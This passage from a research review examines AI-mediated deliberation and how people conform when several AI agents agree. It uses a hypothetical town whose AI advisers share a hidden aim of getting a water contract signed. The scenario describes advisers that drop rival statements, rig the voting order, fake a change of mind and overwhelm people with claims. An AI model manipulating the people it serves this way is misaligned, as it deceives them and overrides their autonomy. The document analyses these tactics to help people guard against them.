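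On average, agreement rose by only about eight points, measured as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, this figure rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five groups.

Minorities made up 29 percent of participants in divided groups. Their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the machine's first statements and 36 percent in its revised ones, but people's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

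Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 participants, in which separate groups discussed the same nine questions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. Good arguments could produce this pattern, but so could a slant in the shared mediator. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the movement of opinion, which counts against slant as the explanation. However, they measured slant only on a scale from agreement to disagreement, so the test could miss a statement that left out an awkward fact.

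*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up without a new experiment, describes another weakness. People may feel badly represented by the candidate statements even if the machine predicts everyone's ranking correctly and counts the rankings fairly. The original system prevented exact duplicates but had no other special mechanism for making the candidates diverse.

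A drafter with an objective could exploit this. In the earlier example with three statements about the water supply, Bills won the count. If the drafter had left out Pipes, Summer would have beaten Bills by six votes to five. If it had left out Bills, Pipes would have beaten Summer by nine to two. The rankings and counts would still have been accurate in both cases. On Habermolt, any agent can add a missing statement, which is a safeguard unless all the agents want to leave it out.

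The drafter's influence could grow with the size of the group. The follow-up suggests that a thousand residents could deliberate at a hundred tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. People could inspect the text at every level, which makes this more transparent than a single summary. But the same drafter would write all 111 texts, and an objection left out of a table's statement would be unlikely to reappear in later ones.

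### The order of voting

If the town votes on the same three statements two at a time, whoever sets the order can choose the winner, because Bills beats Pipes, Pipes beats Summer, and Summer beats Bills.

| First vote | Winner of the first vote then faces | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Bills against Pipes | Summer | Summer |
| Pipes against Summer | Bills | Bills |
| Summer against Bills | Pipes | Pipes |

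The speaking order also matters when there is only one plan. An adviser that knows how the residents lean could suggest that two supporters speak first, which would start a cascade if the others believed the order was random. If five of the eleven residents were supporters, a random order would put two supporters first only 18 percent of the time. A secret, simultaneous vote removes the influence of order, although by then the advisers may have told everyone how the vote is likely to go.

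### How persuasive AI systems are

So far the advisers have only selected facts, and the residents have mostly interpreted them well. Real advisers can also argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

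Conversations with AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject. Elite competitive debaters raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters whose coaching had included practice against the AI that beat them.

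The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had made things up, so people seemed largely unable to notice falsehoods. An adviser may therefore not need to be as carefully honest as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor to persuade people.

Most of the effect wore off. An initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. This is reassuring for distant elections, but less so for a contract that the residents might sign the day after the conversation and then be unable to leave.

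Each of these conversations involved one persuader and one paid volunteer. A second adviser making the same case might add to the effect of the first, or just repeat claims the person had already heard.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment combines all these steps. Such an experiment would need several advisers with a shared objective, a group of people who rely on them for facts and for news of one another, and a decision whose quality the researchers can judge. The Habermas Machine was designed to find broad agreement and had no preferred outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues' systems did have one, but their participants made no decisions together. Habermolt is closer to a real setting, but Low and colleagues point out that when a user edits an opinion, the edit doesn't show whether the agent got it wrong or the user later changed their mind, perhaps after reading the consensus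 statement.

The combined effect may differ from what the separate findings suggest. People who are easy to persuade one at a time might become more sceptical if they notice that everyone's adviser recommends the same contract, or they might find that agreement convincing.

### When building a consensus is legitimate

Good mediators do much of what these advisers do. They select what to pass on, look for wording that everyone can accept and suggest an order for the discussion, and people are often grateful for it. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could bring these benefits to far more people than human facilitators can reach. They also cite evidence that people in well-run deliberations learn more about the issue and become more willing to accept an outcome they did not originally want. In the 2024 experiments, participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

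Neither the absence of pressure nor openness settles the matter, though. The residents who accepted 30 bad plans felt no pressure and knew exactly how the adviser had chosen the inspection. Enríquez and colleagues likewise warn that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works. They consider it a violation of autonomy to distort the information people need, limit their options without their knowledge, or press them towards a particular conclusion. Selective reports about the neighbours would be an example of the first, and a missing candidate statement an example of the second.

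Another way to distinguish a legitimate mediator from advisers that only want a signature is by what they would have done if the facts had favored the opposite conclusion. A legitimate mediator that learned of a serious flaw in the contract would help the residents agree to reject it. Advisers that want a signature would look for a different inspection that supported signing. Some human advocates would do the same, but people usually know whose side a lawyer or salesperson is on, and they can hire another one. Residents who believe their advisers work for them have no reason to look for someone to argue the other side.

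Even a mediator with no preference between outcomes may push too hard for agreement itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues partly accept this. They write that common ground can include a clear statement of what the group disagrees about, and that people can accept an outcome they disagree with because the process was fair. In the town, a mediator could report that all eleven residents want new pipes and that six object to the cost clause, and then leave them to vote.

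## How people respond when several AI agents agree

A resident whose eleven advisers all recommend a water contract may accept it because she thinks they are probably right (informational conformity) or because she doesn't want to disagree with the group (normative conformity). Asch found both effects in his experiments with students. It is less clear that AI agents would have either effect, since agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence and people have little reason to seek a chatbot's approval.

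Acceptance also differs in depth: a resident may comply, saying yes while keeping her doubts, much as an agent can withhold a dissenting answer, or she may convert and no longer have any doubts. This difference affects which remedies can work. Telling her that all eleven advisers run on one model gives her a reason to discount their agreement, but may not make disagreeing any more comfortable. A secret ballot helps only if she still has doubts to act on.

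### Switching to the majority's answer

Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 online workers each guess one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. The workers answered each of 50 cases before and after seeing recommendations from one, three or five AI advisers.

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. GPT-4o only turned the main factors behind each prediction into a readable explanation. Using decision trees let the researchers choose advisers that each got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right but often disagreed with one another. Unlike language models, the advisers could not argue or answer questions.

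Participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time. Their final answers about income were right 74 percent of the time with three advisers and 71 percent with one. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

If the advisers had made independent errors, the majority on a panel of three would have been right 78 percent of the time, and on a panel of five 84 percent. But the researchers had trained them all on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, and the fourth and fifth advisers may have added little. Tsuchiya and Baba favor another explanation, that evenly divided panels confused people.

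The table shows how often participants switched to the panel majority's answer after first disagreeing with it. The margin is the number of advisers in the majority minus the number against.

| Panel | Margin | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Two against one | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Three against two | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Four against one | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
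| Three, unanimous | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Five, unanimous | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

If advisers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each dissenter cancels out one supporter, so only the margin should matter. A panel split three to two is then as informative as a single adviser. But participants followed the single adviser much more often, and they followed three unanimous advisers more often than a panel split four to one. They seem to have responded to unanimity, or to the share of advisers who agreed, as well as to the margin.

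Shared errors are a reason to discount a unanimous panel, so they would not justify this. But some of these comparisons are between different participants, and unanimous panels probably occurred more often on easy cases, where someone who had made a careless mistake would readily correct it.

### What a dissenter prevents

In the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer. When one of the three dissented, they kept it 60 percent of the time.

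Dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice. When participants were wrong and the majority was right, they switched 90 percent of the time if the three advisers agreed and 46 percent if one dissented. The value of a dissenter therefore depends on how often the majority is wrong. In the reoffending task with five advisers, participants who first disagreed with the majority ended up right 67 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37 percent if one adviser dissented. In the income task, they were right less often with a unanimous panel (56 percent) than with one dissenter (75 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. The results varied so much between participants that many probably saw only one or two cases of each kind.

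When four advisers agreed and one disagreed, participants' answers still became more accurate after the advice in all three tasks. When the advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve in any task, and confidence in the income task fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a 0-to-6 scale. This suggests that the town's residents may find one adviser with a specific objection easier to use than a nearly evenly split panel. However, residents can correctly infer from an even split that the advisers don't know.

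### Questions of fact and questions of value

The wish to be correct should matter most when a question has a correct answer. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared questions of fact with questions of value in a study of 127 people in Britain and the United States. Each person discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip.

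Participants talked with three GPT-4o agents for four rounds. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view, while for others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the rest, one agent opposed their view in the first two rounds, two did in the third and all three did in the fourth. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after every round.

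| | All three oppose | One opposes | Opposition spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, value question | 11 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Average change, factual question | 31 points | 24 points | 18 points |
| Changed sides at least once, value question | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Changed sides at least once, factual question | 68% | 51% | 58% |

On questions of value, the number of agents who disagreed with the participant made no difference. On factual questions, unanimous opposition shifted people's opinions more, although it did not make them significantly more likely to change sides. The measure of opinion change includes shifts in either direction, so it also counts people who became more extreme in their original view.

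The group that faced one opponent and the group that faced spreading opposition had the same experience in the first two rounds, so any early difference between them was chance. Each group had about 43 people, which is too few for small differences in the table to be reliable.

Another problem is that the agents always opposed or supported whatever the participant currently thought. If someone gave up the idea that koalas are bears, opposing agents that had just argued against it would start arguing for it, and some participants may have noticed the switch.

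Most town decisions involve both facts and values. For example, a resident may have to judge whether the operator can pass on its costs (a question of fact) and whether low bills matter more than new pipes (a question of value). These results suggest that she would be more likely to give in to unanimous advisers about what the cost clause means than about what she wants from the contract. A wrong belief about the clause could still change her vote.

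### Whether people treat agreement as evidence

Agreement among agents may not always persuade people that the agents are right. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Each group heard the same arguments in the same order, divided among however many agents it had.

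Participants who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one such agent moved 0.2 points away. Participants facing several agents also felt more pressure to agree, but did not report significantly more informational influence. They were no more likely to find the opposing arguments accurate and convincing; between 27 and 37 percent did, with no clear trend. Song and colleagues conclude that people saw the agents' agreement as repetition and gave in to social pressure.

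Tsuchiya and Baba reach a different conclusion from Song and colleagues. Some of their participants said that they followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be correct, and one described the panel as a kind of majority vote. In two of the six groups with several advisers, people who rated the AI as more intelligent also switched more often. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the two studies differ because of the type of question they used, since people look to others for accuracy only when a question has a correct answer. Lee and Lee's results fit this explanation.

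The amount of information the agents provide may matter as much. Each of Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers made its own prediction from a somewhat different set of factors, so their agreement was evidence. Song's additional agents added no new information. Participants in both experiments may therefore have judged fairly sensibly how much evidence agreement provided.

Lee and Lee's factual questions are harder to explain this way. The researchers had told the agents to oppose the participant, so the agents' agreement was not evidence that they were right, but three agents still swayed people more than one did. Three agents also made more arguments than one, so people may have responded to the arguments rather than the number of agents. Only Song and colleagues kept the arguments constant, and theirs is the smallest of these experiments. Their evidence against informational influence is also limited,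 because one of the survey items, "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", doesn't measure whether agreement made an opinion more credible.

People probably treat agreement among AI agents as evidence on factual questions but are poor at telling when they should. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how participants tried to judge whether the agents were independent. Some dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and trusted the dissenter more. Others thought that repetitive agreement sounded scripted, and became more attached to their original view. But participants could judge independence only from the agents' tone, which copies of the same agent can easily vary.

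### Where the feeling of pressure comes from

Normative pressure was weak in most of these experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated it between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, whether they had one adviser or five. Among participants who saw five advisers in the reoffending task, those who felt more pressure switched more often. That correlation was not significant in any of the other five groups with several advisers, so it could be a coincidence.

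Song's participants felt more pressure as the number of agents grew, but few described it in their own words. One of the 31 people who talked with a single agent mentioned pressure, as did six of the 30 who talked with five. Some said they felt left out, and one compared the agents to a high-school clique.

The setting may explain the difference. Song's agents introduced themselves and chatted with the participant, and a host agent pointed out that the other agents all agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers only displayed predictions and explanations. When the researchers gave three of these advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, another 88 participants followed them no more often than others had followed the plain version. Being the only one to disagree in a conversation therefore seems to matter more than whether the agents look human. The town could avoid some of this pressure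 by having the advisers send written reports, with no host to announce that ten of them agree.

### Whether three agents are the most persuasive

The number three stands out in both Song's experiment and Tsuchiya and Baba's, and in Asch's, a majority of three already had nearly its full effect. Song and colleagues think that five opposing agents may provoke reactance (resistance to persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom), but they did not measure it.

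The evidence that three agents have a larger effect than five is weak. In both experiments, three agents had a significantly larger effect than one, while five did not. Neither paper reports a significant difference between three and five on these measures, and with about 30 people per group, chance could easily explain the gap. When Song's agents agreed with the participant, the pattern was the opposite, and five agents made people's opinions more extreme than three did. None of these experiments included a group as large as the town's eleven advisers.

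### Agents that change their minds

A resident may find an adviser more convincing if it first shared her doubts. Sasaki and Inaba tested this with 480 people in Japan in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). One agent tried to persuade each participant to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu listened alongside the participant and raised doubts. Yuu gave in at the third of five turns in two of those groups and never gave in in the other.

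Participants' acceptance rose sharply at the turn when their companion, Yuu, gave in, but hardly changed at the same turn in conversations where Yuu held out. Part of the rise made up for the effect of Yuu's early doubts, which had kept acceptance below that of people with no companion. Participants rated their acceptance afterwards, while rereading the conversation, so knowing that Yuu had given in may have affected their memory.

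The results for the whole conversation are less dramatic than the paper's title. When Yuu and the participant had chatted beforehand, attitudes changed by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale if Yuu gave in than if it held out. But a companion that gave in did not change attitudes significantly more than having no companion, and without the chat it changed them slightly less on average. A companion that held out reduced the change in attitude by 0.36 points compared with having none. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a companion's holding out helps people resist than that its giving in helps persuade them.

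In Lee and Lee's study, opposition that spread as more agents joined the minority had a somewhat similar effect. By the last round of the factual discussion, it had raised people's confidence more than a lone opponent had, but had not changed their opinions more. One participant explained, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Other participants found the sudden changes of side suspicious.

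Advisers with a shared objective could stage such a change of mind. One of the eleven might criticise the cost clause for a week and then announce that the others had answered its concerns. A resident who had relied on it would lose her only ally, and she might take the reversal as evidence that somebody had checked the clause.

### Compliance or conversion

None of these experiments shows that agreement among AI agents changes people's beliefs for long. Lee and Lee asked participants whether they had answered against their true belief because of pressure (compliance) and whether their belief had really changed (conversion). On seven-point scales, the average was 2.2 for compliance and 4.6 for conversion, which suggests that most people did not feel they were merely complying. But people may not notice such pressure or may not like to admit it.

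Lee and Lee interpret their results using the work of the psychologist Serge Moscovici, who argued that majorities mostly produce quick, shallow compliance, while a consistent minority makes people re-examine the question and can convert them later. The submission draft of their paper describes a late effect of the lone dissenter that fits this theory, but its statistics give little support. The differences between the groups did not change significantly over the four rounds, and neither self-reported compliance nor conversion depended on how many agents disagreed.

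To test for conversion, researchers would have to ask people again in private, days or months later. In the water contract case, compliance on the day of the vote would be enough to cause the damage.

### From strangers' incomes to one's own water bill

Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment had little reason to resist their advisers. They were judging Americans whose data was often decades old, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Everything they knew about a case came from a short profile. A resident, by contrast, may know that the pipes under her street burst every winter, which gives her grounds to disagree with a panel. In this respect, the experiment probably overstates how readily people would follow a panel about their own affairs.

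Higher stakes could still make people more likely to side with the panel. In the older experiment that Franzen and Mader review, payment increased conformity on a difficult task, and judging a water contract is also difficult. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched their answers least often in the reoffending task, where the researchers had reminded them how serious such decisions are. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the consequences would have fallen on someone other than the participants.

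Only Sasaki and Inaba asked about something in participants' own lives. They compared how people said they ate before the conversation with how they said they would like to eat after it, but did not record what they actually ate.

The direction of these effects is therefore more useful to the town than their size. In all three of Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, people switched more often when the panel was unanimous than when it was divided, so the same would probably happen with a contract. How often they would switch is harder to predict, because the rate with three unanimous advisers ranged from 56 to 84 percent across fairly similar tasks.

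The experiments also ended within about an hour, whereas residents might hear from their advisers for weeks. Tsuchiya and Baba expect disagreement among advisers to have a stronger effect when people have time to deliberate. A resident who heard one objection to the cost clause could read the clause herself or ask a neighbour who had read it.

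## How to keep dissent alive inside the discussion

An objection to the cost clause can help the residents only if one of their representatives raises it and the others consider it. The discussion can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy: no representative thinks of the objection, one thinks of it but keeps quiet, or one raises it and the others ignore it.

| Failure | In the town | Methods that may help |
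|---|---|---|
| Dissent never arises | All eleven misread the cost clause | New information, or a critic with orders to look for objections |
| Dissent is withheld | One representative reads the clause correctly but votes with the rest | Sealed first answers, anonymous rounds, private ballots, instructions to speak up |
| Dissent is voiced and ignored | One representative explains the clause, but the decision takes no account of it | Feedback that includes reasons, smaller conversations, a minority statement, the "surprisingly popular" rule |

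Mansuri and colleagues distinguish between dissent that an agent withholds and dissent that the other agents ignore. Telling agents to speak up reduces withholding, but it achieves little if the other agents stick to what they have already said or rarely reach the right answer when they reconsider.

The town can't tell which failure it has without a record of what each representative thought before the discussion. If all eleven accepted the plan in their first answers, dissent never arose. If four rejected it and the transcript contains no objection, those four withheld their dissent.

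Asking the agents afterwards is a poor substitute, because their answers may have changed by then. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked at activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The agents answered questions that depend on an intermediate fact. For example, answering "What is the capital of the country where this composer was born?" requires knowing the country. In three of the four models, agents that had given in to their peers still represented the fact behind their original answer, along with the one behind their peers' answer. The paper calls this a represented premise and not a belief, which seems right, because a person who has truly changed her mind also remembers what she used to think.

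### Writing before talking

The nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven designed in the late 1960s, makes people write down their views before they talk. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) and *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* describe the steps, which would look like this in the town:

1. Each representative reads the contract alone and submits its points and a first answer. A program keeps these sealed until all eleven have arrived.
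2. The representatives take turns to state one point each, and a facilitator records it word for word. Nobody comments, and the turns continue until nobody has anything to add.
3. The group clarifies each point on the list.
4. Everyone casts a preliminary vote and explains it.
5. Everyone considers the explanations in private and votes again.

The cost clause therefore goes on the list before its supporter knows how unpopular the objection is. The preliminary vote is a risk with agents because it shows all of them where the majority stands. A town worried about conformity could keep the explanations and drop the vote count.

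Enríquez and colleagues report that some deliberation websites use the opposite order, requiring people to engage with others' views before contributing their own. That may produce more considerate comments, but nobody will know what the participants would have written by themselves.

### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, goes further by keeping the members apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers. They then answer again, usually for two or three rounds in total, and the facilitator takes the average or median of the last round. In the classical version, anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the group's estimates may have to explain why.

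Suppose nine representatives estimate that the contract will raise the average bill by £20 a year, and two estimate £90 because of the cost clause. If the summary gives only the median, £20, the two have a reason to doubt themselves and the nine don't learn why the two disagree. Including the reasons for each estimate would let the nine check the clause.

Rowe and Wright (2001) compared these kinds of feedback in an experiment they describe in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. People who received reasons without averages changed their estimates less readily than those who received averages or no feedback. But their changes were more often improvements, and their accuracy increased most over the rounds.

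*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments at RAND in which students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. Face-to-face discussion more often made the group's estimate worse, while anonymous feedback, as used in Delphi groups, more often improved it. Rowe and Wright later counted five studies in which Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups, one in which they lost and one tie. Delphi groups also beat a simple average of people who never interacted in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two.

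The counts don't measure how large the advantage was, and the studies used different versions of the method, often with students answering almanac questions. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Rowe and Wright's more cautious view, that some versions work and that the type of feedback matters, fits the later evidence better.

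Convergence doesn't prove that a discussion has succeeded. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that opinions usually drew closer with each round, which could mean that people were learning or that they were drifting towards the average. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that defining consensus as numerical agreement can suppress dissent.

In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), one language model plays a panel of experts with different personas, and a model also serves as the mediator, summarising the main arguments for higher and lower estimates. Anonymity removes the influence of a particular speaker, but it can't make the experts' errors independent when one model plays them all.

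The mediator can also drop objections from its summary, and Enríquez and colleagues note that summaries by language models often under-represent minority views. The instructions in *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) are meant to prevent this. In one version, the moderator must keep every distinct point, must not "manufacture disagreement", and must not call a view correct just because several agents repeat it. The town could check compliance by letting each representative confirm that its point appears in the summary.

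### The ballot at the end

A private final ballot lets an agent vote against the majority without announcing it. Some real jurors vote with the majority while privately preferring another verdict, according to research cited in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, and a secret ballot would let them vote for the verdict they prefer. In *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a nominal-group study about medicines for older people, participants voted anonymously online and could add a reason whenever they voted no. Agents should have the same option, because residents can't tell from a "no" alone which clause to read.

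In the town, each representative's vote should be hidden from the other representatives but visible to the resident it represents, so that she can check whether it voted as she wished.

Private ballots can preserve dissent only if agents still disagree when they vote. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with three adversaries, agents that privately held the true answer publicly endorsed the false one in just 2.3 percent of turns, so a private ballot would have recovered few votes. It would mostly have revealed how many agents had adopted the false answer without saying so, which is useful to know but would not have corrected the decision.

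### Telling agents to disagree

*Free-MAD* (2025) has agents list their own reasoning, identify specific errors in each other's, check whether they made the same mistakes, and then decide whether to change their answer. Under its instructions, "majority opinion cannot be used as a basis for adoption," and an agent that can't tell who is right should keep its own conclusion. The instructions also open with a warning that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers, which might lead representatives that take it seriously to distrust an honest engineer.

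*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) requires agents to name the peers they disagree with and give reasons. They must also commit to an answer and can't choose "unknown." This makes hedging harder, but it forces an unsure agent to either agree or dissent. When the discussion is about a contract, "I can't tell what this clause means" may be the most valuable thing a representative could report.

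Instructions can also make the evidence harder to interpret. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which studies when to overturn a majority, tells an agent running on GPT-4o-mini to change its answer only if it finds a real error in its own reasoning, and tells another, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that confident-sounding arguments can sometimes sway it. If the first agent holds out longer than the second, the difference may come from the instructions or from the models.

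Making agents stubborn also makes wrong dissenters stubborn. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measures how often a correct minority agent gives in to a wrong majority, and how often a wrong minority agent accepts a correct majority's answer. The table shows the results on a set of mathematics problems for ordinary debate, two rival methods, and the paper's own method, DEAR, which adjusts the relationships between debating agents as the group's state changes.

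| Method | Accuracy | Correct dissenters who gave in | Wrong dissenters who accepted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 76.3% | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| DMAD | 78.8% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| CortexDebate | 69.3% | 23.3% | 59.6% |
| DEAR | 85.0% | 18.3% | 82.5% |

CortexDebate kept 28 more of every 100 correct dissenters from giving in than ordinary debate did, but it left 14 more of every 100 wrong ones uncorrected, and its accuracy was 7 points lower. At those rates, it leaves more dissenters with the right answer than ordinary debate does only if dissenters are right more than about a third of the time.

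DEAR did better on both counts, on these questions and on three other sets. This encouraging result suggests that agents can become independent without ceasing to listen to each other. But the comparison comes from the paper that proposes DEAR, and it used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and questions with known answers.

### Who sees whose answer

Limiting what each agent sees can help a minority without any instruction. In the mathematical model by Mansuri and colleagues, the critical withholding rate exists only if agents see at least three others. If each agent sees only one other answer per round, an agent that sees the dissenter's answer treats it as the majority view. Agents that give way then adopt the right answer about as often as the wrong one, so the gains and losses cancel. The right answer can then spread from a small minority as long as some agents speak openly and reconsidering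 leads to the right answer more often than to the wrong one.

This result comes only from the model, because the experiments kept the pattern of communication fixed. Information would also spread more slowly if the representatives met in pairs. A fact that one of them knew would need at least four rounds to reach all eleven, and some would probably forget to pass it on.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a practical version with randomised subgroups. The groups change every round, and each agent remembers only what it has heard. At the end, a leader agent writes up the result from a selection of the most recent rounds. The leader may never see a first-round objection that nobody answered, so the town would want it to read the sealed first answers as well.

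### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

If nobody objects, a group can appoint a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that this is a weak replacement for a person who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant judged how much compensation someone should receive, and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as coming from other participants. Two of these supposed participants shared the real participant's preference for a low sum. A third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high sum. The researchers told some participants that this was B's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same either way. Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case.

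Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study a devil's advocate mainly led people to think up more support for their original view. They then compared real dissent with devil's advocates whose true opinion matched the assigned position, opposed it, or was unknown. Real dissent produced more and better solutions than any of these advocates, including those who believed the position they were assigned. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one cannot really argue with a person who is pretending.

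Assigned dissent can still help, and a group with no real dissenter has few other options. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate developed better assumptions, but worked more slowly, than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which a group sets a plan against a counter-plan. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* describes natural dissent as more effective than contrived dissent, but still lists devil's advocacy among the ways to create dissent.

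The devil's advocate role can be cruder for AI agents than anything Nemeth tested. The devil agent in *RedDebate* (2025) must reject its targets' answers whether or not they are correct. Such an agent would object to good and bad water contracts alike, so residents would learn nothing from the fact that it objected. Only the content of its objection could help them, and somebody would have to check it.

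The agent may also play the part badly. According to *Digital Pantheon* (2026), training on human ratings makes models more conformist and helpful, so they have difficulty staying partisan. Other research has found that role-play instructions can worsen a model's reasoning.

A representative's dissent is authentic in a useful sense if it comes from the representative's principal. The agent whose resident has told it about the burst pipes has a reason to object that it would not have if the pipes were sound. That doesn't show that other agents would take its objection more seriously than a devil's advocate's. Nemeth's participants were people, and they responded to what they believed about B's sincerity. It would be easy to repeat her design with language models as the listeners, giving them identical arguments and changing only whether the dissenter is labeled as sincere or as a devil's advocate.

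Hiding who dissents can make a sincere objection easier to dismiss. In the system described in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a person who disagrees with a powerful colleague can send a private message to an AI agent in the group chat. The agent rephrases the objection and posts it under its own name, mixed with counterarguments it has invented. The others can't tell which are which, which protects the dissenter, but they may dismiss the real objection as another invented one. In the town, a label such as "at least one resident holds this view" would make the objection somewhat harder to dismiss and still protect the resident.

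### A minority statement

A group can preserve dissent that it has heard and overruled by publishing the minority's view beside the decision. *Living constitutions*, a 2026 paper on the rules that people might write together for an AI model, proposes marking each provision as settled or contested and recording the minority's version of the contested ones. It compares the minority versions to the dissenting opinions of constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. A recorded dissent is a ready-made proposal for the next revision. The record also lets people notice if the same members lose every time.

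The same drafter should write both the majority's and the minority's provisions. *Living constitutions* predicts that if a separate body drafts the minority's provisions, they will be systematically worse written than the majority's, and calls this a quiet way of losing an argument that the record claims to preserve. The drafter of the water contract may itself want it signed, so the dissenters should also have to approve their text.

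The definition of "contested" suits the town less well. It covers disagreement that persists after informed discussion and follows people's social position, and excludes disagreement that more information would resolve. The objection of a lone engineer who reads the cost clause correctly meets neither condition, and a majority could easily classify it as a misunderstanding. The town should publish factual objections too, preferably with the clause they refer to and the majority's reply.

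A minority statement reaches the residents even though it doesn't change the vote. A single specific objection can be enough to make people resist an otherwise unanimous panel.

### The answer that is more popular than expected

The "surprisingly popular" rule uses a minority's knowledge to change the decision itself. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg. They also expect to be outnumbered, whereas those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them.

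Each person therefore gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it. Suppose seven of the eleven representatives (64 percent) vote to accept the contract, but on average the eleven predicted that 80 percent would. Rejection gets 36 percent instead of the predicted 20, so the rule selects rejection.

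A simple model shows why this can be sensible. In it, three in four such plans are good. Each representative judges independently and likes 90 percent of good plans and 60 percent of bad ones, and all of them know these figures. A representative that likes the plan thinks it is 82 percent likely to be good and predicts that 85 percent will accept it. One that dislikes the plan thinks it is 43 percent likely to be good and predicts that 73 percent will accept it. If seven representatives like the plan and four dislike it, their average prediction is 80 percent.

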